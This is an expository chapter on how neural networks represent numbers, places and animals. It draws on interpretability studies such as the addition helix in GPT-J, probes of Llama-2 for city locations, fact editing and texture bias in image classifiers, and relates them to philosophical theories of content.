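*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tests three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model represents every number and answer in these sums as a single token.

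In GPT-J, one direction in the activity rose steadily from 0 to 99, like a number line. Other parts of the activity repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Zhou and colleagues had already described such repeating components in 2024, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. A point that moves along a line while it circles around it traces a helix, the shape of a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the activity pattern for a number $a$ is roughly

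$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. $C$ is a table of weights that they fitted to the model's activity. The formula describes each number with nine values: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each period.

We can picture each period as a dial, on which the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360° \times a/T$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, much as three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. On the dial with period 10, each unit takes up 36°, so for 6 + 9:

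$$216° + 324° = 540°, \qquad 540° - 360° = 180°, \qquad 180° / 36° = 5$$

The dial with period 10 gives 5, the units digit of 15. On the dial with period 100, each unit takes up 3.6°, so the angles for 6 and 9 (21.6° and 32.4°) add up to 54°, which is 15. A small error on this dial could turn 15 into 14 or 16, but the period-10 dial would correct it because its neighbouring positions are ten times further apart. The numbers 15 and 115 share a position on all four dials, so only the linear part can separate them.

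A number line alone would be a poor tool for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fitted GPT-J's number patterns almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$). But when they added numbers along that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by patching it in. For example, they might run GPT-J on "20+9", replace the activity for 20 with the pattern that the formula gives for 6, and measure how much the model's raw score for "15" rises. The table lists the largest rise at any layer for addition and five other tasks. For comparison, it also lists the effects of patching in the recorded activity and of patching in a general-purpose summary that keeps the nine directions along which the activity varies most.

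| Task | Recorded activity | Helix | General summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of $a \div 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The evidence for the helix is strong for addition. The helix still worked for numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions harmed addition about as much as removing the number's whole activity pattern. But the general summary worked better than the helix on three of the other tasks, so the patterns probably contain something useful about numbers that the formula leaves out.

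Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes a sum. Attention copies the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, mostly in layers 9–14. Feed-forward steps in layers 14–18 build the helix for $a + b$, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

They couldn't find out exactly how the middle layers build the new helix. Adding two activity patterns doesn't add their angles. One way to do that is the identity

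$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 216° and 324°, the angle-addition identity gives about (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1, the cosine of 180°. But the identity needs products, which GPT-J's units don't calculate directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses something like this identity, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. In Llama, the helix for the answer had a weaker effect, which suggests that Llama also uses other methods.

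GPT-J's mistakes in addition are consistent with it tracking different parts of a number separately. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, so the units digit was right. Failed carrying doesn't seem to explain these errors, because the answers that were 10 too low didn't come disproportionately from sums that needed a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors arise in the last layers, which raise the scores of answers 10 apart together. If so, GPT-J can represent a sum correctly and still give the wrong answer.

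The account covers only numbers that fit in one token. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, read each digit separately and need extra steps to combine them. Models also seem to make different errors on longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which errors in ten-digit addition tended to be off by one, because noise pushed a carry signal over a digit boundary.

### Periodic patterns that carry little information

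The repeating components would be weak evidence without the interventions. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including word lists that predate modern language models. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, which involves no network. This is probably because people write round numbers disproportionately often, as *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) notes.

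Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 component in its number patterns. Yet linear probes trained to read the units digit scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on the LSTM, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A period-10 component only requires the *average* pattern for numbers ending in 3 to differ from the average for numbers ending in another digit. If the patterns within each group vary widely, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that the component is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed. They also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. The transformer still developed the periodic components, but the probes did no better than chance.

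This undermines any argument that periodic components alone show a representation of number. It weakens Kantamneni and Tegmark's argument much less, because they changed the patterns and got different sums. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) adds evidence from outside arithmetic, reporting that probes built on periodic functions could recover numbers in ordinary sentences from the activity of six models.

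### Counting the characters in a line

A model can also track a quantity that doesn't appear as a numeral in the text. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line in such a text will break, a model has to track the current line's length, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, which don't come with their lengths.

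*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic first published in October 2025, investigated how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In one example, the lines hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word needs ten, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

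In early layers, the researchers found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. One covers about 35 to 55 characters and another about 45 to 65. When the researchers averaged the activity at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions.

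The model represents the count along a curve through several dimensions rather than a single line, even though a linear probe could predict the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$). The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the activities much larger. On a line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or require very large activities at one end.

The model represents the line width on a similar curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks, and attention compares this width with the character count. In the residual stream, the patterns for a count of 40 and a width of 40 point in only loosely similar directions. One attention component rotates the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. It therefore responds strongly when a line is nearly full, whatever the width. By itself, it would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining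 characters, so the model combines several components that respond at different distances from the end of the line.

In late layers, the model represents the space left in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

The interventions support this account. Removing the directions that carry the count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers also took the example with 42 characters and replaced its activity pattern with the average pattern for other counts. Altering only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

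Researchers also caused errors without directly editing the model's internal activity. The string "@@" appears in records of changes to source code, where it can mark a new place to start counting. When they inserted it into ordinary text without changing the line's length, attention components that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

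This looks like misrepresentation, and it seems to have arisen without outside intervention, unlike the errors caused by editing Othello-GPT's internal board. To confirm this, researchers could restore the pattern for the true count and check whether the line break returns.

### Number neurons in animals

Single neurons in humans, monkeys and crows respond most strongly to a preferred number of dots and less strongly to numbers further away, according to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*. Neurons that prefer larger numbers respond to a wider range of numbers, as do Claude's features for longer lines. *Numerosity as a visual property* reports that newborn chicks have number-selective neurons too, so at least some of this selectivity may be inborn.

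Other neurons vary their activity in a graded way with the number of items. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found such neurons in monkeys for 2 to 32 items, regardless of the items' size, density or colour. Controlling for these properties matters because a picture with more dots usually differs in other ways too. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* describes a long-running proposal that animals and people respond to density or fine contrast rather than number, but it also cites extensive evidence that people perceive number itself more quickly and accurately.

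### Why numbers are hard for causal theories

Numbers are a difficult test for theories of content. On the usual view, they are abstract objects, so the number seven has no location and causes nothing. A theory on which a pattern stands for whatever causes it can't explain how a pattern could stand for seven. It can explain how a pattern could stand for the numeral "7", since numerals in the input do cause activity. Fodor's comparison of causal links doesn't help, because it also relies on the represented thing causing the thought, as zebras cause thoughts of zebras.

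Measuring information also doesn't explain how a pattern represents a number. A pattern can carry information about which numeral is in the prompt, and a probe said to read the number measures this relation to the input. But every pattern carries 0 bits about the fact that seven is prime, because seven is prime whatever the prompt contains, so there is no uncertainty to reduce.

Causal theories explain representations of collections more easily than representations of numbers themselves. Four dots on a screen can affect a monkey's eye, and a line with 42 characters can affect a model's input. A causal theory might explain how a state comes to stand for four dots, but it would still have to explain what that state has in common with the "4" in "4 + 3 = 7", where nothing is being counted.

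Theories that explain representation by structure and use don't require numbers to cause anything. The helix patterns are related to one another as numbers are, since the model combines the patterns for 6 and 9 into the pattern for 15. Later layers depend on this relation to produce the right answer. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, that dependence could give the patterns numerical content.

The structure of addition alone still allows several interpretations. If every state stood for twice the usual number, the states for 6, 9 and 15 would stand for 12, 18 and 30, and every addition would still be correct. Multiplication rules this interpretation out, because 2 × 3 = 6 would become 4 × 6 = 12, which is false. Counting also rules it out if the model uses the same state for 3 in arithmetic and when it follows "three apples" with a list of three items. As with the bits 10, each further use of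 a state reduces the number of interpretations that fit.

### Numbers, numerals or lengths

The helix could still represent numerals instead of numbers. "6 + 9 = 15" is a fact about numbers, but training rewards the model for following a rule about which numeral to write after "6 + 9 =". The two readings make the same predictions about these sums, as with Othello-GPT's board and its list of moves.

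Several findings suggest that the way numbers are written affects how models represent them. GPT-J's number line has a sharp break at 100, where numerals gain a third digit. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 also suit decimal notation. When Fu and colleagues trained small models on addition in base 15, probes could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers are. 200 and 199 are close in value, but as strings they differ in every digit, while "200" and "100" differ in only one. On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and string distance alone explained about 21%. When the prompt said that the inputs were integers, string distance still explained about 16%.

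Decimal periods in a system's activity are weaker evidence than they seem that it represents numerals rather than numbers, because they are a feature of the carrier, the activity that does the representing. A mechanical adding machine with ten positions on each wheel also follows decimal notation, and we still say that it adds numbers. A better test is whether different notations lead to the same internal relations. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared digits with number words. In the language model BERT, "3" and "three" lay in different regions of the activity space, but the numbers from 1 to 9 were arranged similarly in both notations. In Qwen2.5-Math, one direction separated odd from even numbers in both notations. This second result may be weaker evidence, since the test sentences included ones like "The set of odd numbers includes three", and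 the model could have taken the property from the word "odd".

The helix probably represents numbers, at least when the model adds, though the model's activity patterns for numbers also contain information about the digits. A stronger test would be to replace the helix for "four" in a written-out sum like "four plus nine" with the helix for the digit "6", and check whether the answer changes to "fifteen".

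The line-breaking patterns can't stand for numerals, because the text needn't contain any. They seem to represent the length of a line, which could be measured in characters or as width on the page. When every character is equally wide, these two measures always vary together. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model could use physical width instead of character count if the original document had letters of different widths. In such a document, a line of 42 narrow letters would be shorter than a line of 42 wide ones, so an experimenter could test whether the patterns track character count or width.

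## How systems represent cities and places

Cities are in some ways easier than numbers for theories of content to handle. A city has a location and causes things, including much of what people write about it, so a causal theory can at least begin to explain how a pattern represents it. A city is also one particular thing, so a pattern that stands for Paris has to stand for that city and not for cities in general. If the pattern also encodes how Paris is related to other places, we can check those relations against an atlas.

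### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They fed each name to the models, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. If $A$ is a table with one row of activity per place and $Y$ holds the true coordinates, the probe's weights $W$ minimise

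$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places.

The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average location. With the largest model (70 billion weights), the probes scored 0.91 on places around the world that they had not been trained on. The equivalent scores were 0.86 for the United States and only 0.36 for New York City. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did barely better, and prompts that asked for the coordinates made little difference.

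A high score doesn't require the model to have a map. Suppose it has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on, with nothing that relates the countries to one another. A probe could still calculate

$$\text{latitude} \approx 46 \times (\text{in France}) + 36 \times (\text{in Japan}) + \dots$$

This puts every French town in the middle of France. The geographic information would then come from the probe, which learned the numbers 46 and 36 from its training labels.

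Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested for it by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training. For each place, they counted what share of the other predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5. With the largest model, leaving a country out raised its error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location, because the model might instead have directions for larger regions that cross borders. When they left out a borough of New York City, the error was 0.43, little better than chance.

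They also looked for single units whose weights lined up with the probe's directions, and set some of them to zero in the smallest model. Zeroing one unit worsened the model's predictions most in descriptions of local climates, such as the code for a tropical savanna. Zeroing another worsened them most in sentences like one that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model evidently uses these units for something geographical, but the second result could equally have come from a unit that tracked longitude or one that tracked only whether a place is in Europe.

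### How much of the map is in the words

Place names themselves contain clues about location. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors on nothing but the short letter sequences in each name. Their score is a floor that a probe has to beat before it tells us anything about the model. The share of the remaining distance that the probe covers is

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

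For places around the world and the largest model, that is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.77.

| Places | Spelling alone | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights | $U$ for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The world and US results hold up under this test, but the New York result doesn't. The largest model had its biggest relative advantage on New York, so Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. But many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may just be better at using these clues.

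A more demanding comparison gives the probe word associations as well as spelling. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers calculated from how often words occur near each other, so no network processes the place name. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave scores of 0.50–0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places that share a name, reached 0.79. On the same places, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 scored about 0.89, and its typical error was much smaller (758 km against 2,448 km).

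Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average location in each place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz replaced every prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, Llama-2's score went up. Country membership, the explanation Gurnee and Tegmark worried about, therefore accounts for much of their result, but not all of it, because the order within countries was better than chance.

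Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probes' training data. Every probe then did worse on the missing continent than always guessing its average location would have. This doesn't rule out a map, because a model could encode location in a form that a linear probe can read only within the region it was trained on. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on the distance between the places. For idealised, evenly spaced cases, they prove that word vectors trained on such counts vary in waves across the map. A probe can rebuild the coordinates by adding up waves of different lengths, but a sum that fits Europe and Asia may be badly wrong in South America.

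The same theory predicts the circle of months, and it suggests that much of the map comes from statistics of the text, not from reasoning about geography. The map could still represent real places. People mention nearby places together because they are near each other, so a cartographer could draw a useful map from travellers' letters alone. Whether the system's map represents places depends on whether the system uses it.

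### Recoverable or used?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between a model's states and the world grounds representation only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success. Otherwise, the match might be a coincidence or a by-product. For example, a model's states could match the statistics of place names, which match geography, but only the match with the statistics might explain what the model writes.

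Soon after the probing study appeared, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, uses its representation of a city's location. They shifted the activity for a city's name so that a probe decoded a location closer to the true one or further from it, and had the model name the city's country. Accuracy fell to almost zero when they shifted the activity away from the true location, and rose by only 0.18 percentage points when they shifted it closer.

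Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing about as well as it could. But a large enough shift can ruin an answer for many reasons, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the model was using coordinates. In a more specific test, the researchers shifted the model's representation of Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. A classifier they had trained on the model's last layer then gave Argentina and Brazil higher scores and Japan and China lower ones, as one would expect if the coordinates mattered. The change was too small to alter the classifier's answer, though, and the classifier wasn't part of the model.

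Steering has worked better for simple spatial relations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering along spatial directions changed answers about objects' positions in 74.3% of cases, and in all 100 cases for "above". The study tested relations between objects, not the remembered locations of cities.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Another approach starts from a single fact and looks for the states that a model uses to recall it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" as the right answer, it works as follows:

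1. Run the model normally, and record every activity pattern and the probability of "Paris".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the lists of numbers for "The Eiffel Tower". The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activity for one token at one layer. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.
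4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the noisy run, and 0.6 after one state is restored. That state's effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it evidently carries much of what the model needs to answer "Paris".

Restoring states near the end of the sentence in late layers had a large effect, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The more interesting effect was at the last token of the landmark's name, in the feed-forward steps of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these steps work like a look-up table, taking in the pattern for a subject and returning information about that subject.

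They then edited the table. If the weights $W$ turn the Eiffel Tower's pattern $k$ into an output $Wk$, and $v$ is an output that makes the model answer "Rome", the new weights are

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,c^\top}{c^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The researchers chose the vector $c$ to change the patterns for other subjects as little as possible. The edit lasts because it changes the weights, not just the activity in one run. The edited model put the tower in Rome even when the researchers reworded the prompt, and the longer passages it wrote often fitted the new location.

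Meng and colleagues acknowledged that the edit does not work in reverse. A model that has learned to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" won't necessarily name the tower when a prompt asks for landmarks in Rome. The link from Rome to the tower needs a separate edit. By contrast, moving the tower to Rome on a paper map would change both answers, along with the tower's distance from everything else.

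Cohen and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that edited models often fail to update facts that follow from the edit, such as which country a relocated landmark is now in. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) found that edits can also spread too far. Merely mentioning the edited subject could push the model towards the new answer in sentences about something else.

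Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were not reliably the best layers to edit. A successful edit to a layer therefore does not show that the model normally stores the fact there.

These failures suggest that the edit changed a link from the tower's name to some of its attributes, rather than a single representation of where the tower is. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the representation of one square changed all the legal moves that depended on it.

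### From Dallas to Austin

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. This seems to take two steps, whereas recalling where a landmark is takes one. The model could reach "Austin" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It might also have learned a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin".

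The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward steps with sparse features and traced how strongly each active feature influenced others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that favour naming a capital, raised the probability of "Austin". The model also used a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

The strongest evidence came from replacing Texas, the intermediate step, with other places. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. When they added features for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta". The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, such as the Canadian province of British Columbia, though some of these features had to be added at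 greater strength.

The swaps are better evidence that a model uses its representations than the collapse in GPT-Neo, because each swap led to a specific, predictable answer. They also show that later layers can use the same operation to find the capitals of different places. But the traces come from an approximate replacement for the model, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

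The Dallas case requires the model to represent which places contain which others, but not how far apart they are. That fits Barenholtz's finding that country membership explains most of the accuracy of the coordinate probes. Other models also contain related information about containment. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a group of features in Mistral-7B that responds to cities such as Chicago and Paris, countries such as France, and continents such as Europe.

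### One bridge or bridges in general

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a good test of whether a carrier can stand for one particular thing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes this feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to English descriptions of the bridge, mentions of it in several other languages, and photographs of it. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder only on activity from text, so the response to photographs is hard to explain if the feature stands for the words "Golden Gate Bridge".

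The features with the most similar directions were for other things in and around San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Golden State Warriors basketball team. In this part of the activity space, closeness seems to reflect association as much as physical type. Location could explain why Alcatraz is close to the bridge, but not why a basketball team is.

With this feature amplified, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge and suggested spending ten dollars to drive across it and pay the toll. It also brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations when Anthropic let the public try it. Amplification therefore produced facts about one particular bridge, not about bridges in general. The outputs varied instead of repeating a single claim about the bridge, as we would expect if the feature represents a concept and not a proposition.

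Other bridges are the harder case. The researchers found that a feature's strong activity usually matched its label well, while weak activity was less specific. Suppose the feature is weakly active for a sentence about the Forth Road Bridge, a suspension bridge in Scotland. There are at least three explanations:

- **Broader content:** the feature stands for famous suspension bridges.
- **Misrepresentation:** the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model has partly mistaken one bridge for the other.
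- **Overlap:** the two bridges have similar directions, and later layers ignore the weak activity.

The amplification results count against the first explanation, because amplifying a feature for suspension bridges in general should have made the model mention other bridges too. An experimenter could distinguish between the other two by removing the weak activity and checking whether the model makes fewer mistakes about the Scottish bridge, such as putting it in California. If nothing changes, overlap is the better explanation.

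### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can also answer questions about a city accurately while representing it poorly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models almost always predicted legal next turns and usually found valid routes between new pairs of points. Linear probes could usually identify the current intersection from the models' activity.

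The researchers then tested whether the models treated the city as one consistent network of streets. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, and routes that reach different intersections should allow different ones. The models trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of them running in impossible directions or passing over other streets.

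These faults had little effect on ordinary journeys, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, one model's share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to about 67%. Models trained on random walks through the city did much better. Random walks include many turns that an efficient driver would never take, so they reveal more of the street network.

The reconstructed map shows which streets would explain the model's directions, and was not read from the model's internal activity. The model may have no single internal map but instead combine many local rules that work on common routes. In either case, legal turns and a successful position probe were poor evidence that the model had a coherent map of Manhattan.

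*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 follow-up by Vafa and colleagues, tested what a trained model carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well, and then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces between them. Its predictions then implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed with the data the researchers used, although a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have learned the forces easily. In related experiments on Othello, models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. A model may thus keep the distinctions it needs to predict the next token and lose others that a full representation of the world would include.

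*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for real places. Language models learned to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from coordinates written as text, and they were good at recovering the associations they had seen in training. They described areas withheld from training better when they received location as a continuous input that encodes which places are close together.

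Place cells suggest what a more usable map would look like. They are found in the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain, and each is most active when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another through strong connections, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. Williams describes models in which a rat's brain plans a route by running this network while the rat stays still, using the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, a false link between two cells could send the rat into a wall. The experiments on Llama-2 haven't shown that anything the model does depends on its coordinates in this way.

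## How systems represent animals

Unlike "Paris", the word "cat" covers millions of animals, so a pattern that stands for cats has to include hairless cats and kittens and leave out foxes. Fur, pointed ears and the word "meow" often go with cats, and a network that responds to only one of these will still get most pictures of cats right, so its accuracy doesn't show that it represents cats. A frog that snaps at black pellets as well as flies raises the same problem, but with a network, researchers can design the pictures and inspect every unit.

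### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, described a unit that became famous in 2012 as the "cat neuron". They trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights for three days on 10 million unlabelled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network only had to reconstruct its input while keeping its activity sparse, much as later sparse autoencoders do with activity patterns.

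The researchers then looked for a unit that responded to cats. They collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activity and recorded the best accuracy at sorting the two groups. The best unit sorted about 75% of the pictures correctly. Always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%, and the best unit in an untrained copy of the network scored 66.0%. When they calculated which image would activate the unit most, the result looked like a cat's face.

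The unit clearly carries information about cat faces, but it got about 7,200 pictures wrong. That number slightly understates its error rate, because the researchers chose the unit and its threshold using the same pictures they scored it on. They concluded that the network had learned the concept of a cat face, but the test couldn't show that much. The other pictures were a random selection rather than lookalikes such as foxes, so a unit that responds to furry faces in general might have done about as well. The researchers also didn't alter the unit to see whether anything else in the network depended on it.

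### A cat with elephant skin

Cats and fur nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so these photographs can't easily show which of the two a network is responding to. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make pictures that separate the two. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small tables of weights at every position in an image. One was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

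For an ordinary photograph of a cat, ResNet-50 assigned 71.1% probability to "tabby cat" and 17.3% to "grey fox". When the image was edited to give the cat the texture of elephant skin, the top answer became "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, although a person could still easily see the cat's outline, ears and face.

They showed 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture to ten people and four networks. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

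$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Networks' reliance on texture over shape seems to come mostly from the training pictures. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five answers 70% of the time, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. A network with the same limit, trained and tested on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, did so only 10% of the time. Training ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

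### Cats, cat shapes or fur

Suppose a state in the original ResNet-50 raises the score for "cat" and responds only to texture. Whether it makes mistakes depends on what it stands for:

| If the state stands for | Active for a photo of a cat | Inactive for a cat with elephant skin | Active for an elephant with cat fur | Inactive for a smooth china cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | correct | mistake | mistake | correct |
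| cat shapes | correct | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| cat fur | correct | correct | correct | correct |

The second picture was made from two photographs, one of a cat and one of an elephant's skin. The first row assumes that the picture shows a cat, as most people would say, but that isn't obvious.

The theories of content disagree about what this state represents, much as they did about the frog. Neander's theory supports the reading that it represents fur, since training made the state respond to texture. Millikan's supports the reading that it represents cats, because later layers use the state and training rewarded them for producing the label "cat" when the picture showed a cat.

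The final answer "Indian elephant" is wrong on either theory, because people fixed the meaning of that label. The theories differ on where the error occurs. If the state stands for cats, the error is in the state itself. If it stands for fur, the state correctly indicates that there is no cat fur, and the error comes later, when the network treats the missing fur as evidence that there is no cat.

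To help decide whether "fur" or "cats" better describes the state, an experimenter could test what else the state affects. If amplifying it also raised the scores for fur coats and rugs, "fur" would be the better description. If it affected only labels for cats, the case for "cats" would be stronger. The result on conflicting pictures isn't enough to decide, because it shows only which cue had more influence, not how later layers generally use the state.

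A network may also contain information about shape without using it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found shape information in the deeper layers of such networks, although the networks didn't consistently use it to classify pictures. A probe for cat shapes could succeed on a network that labels a cat repainted with an elephant's texture as an elephant.

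### Was it really texture?

Burgert and colleagues also think that Geirhos and colleagues' pictures exaggerated the effect. The "texture" often included contours and parts of objects, and it covered the background as well as the animal, so the pictures contained more texture than shape. Participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large tiles destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact, while shuffling 36 small tiles also breaks up parts such as ears and eyes. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

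| | Nine tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

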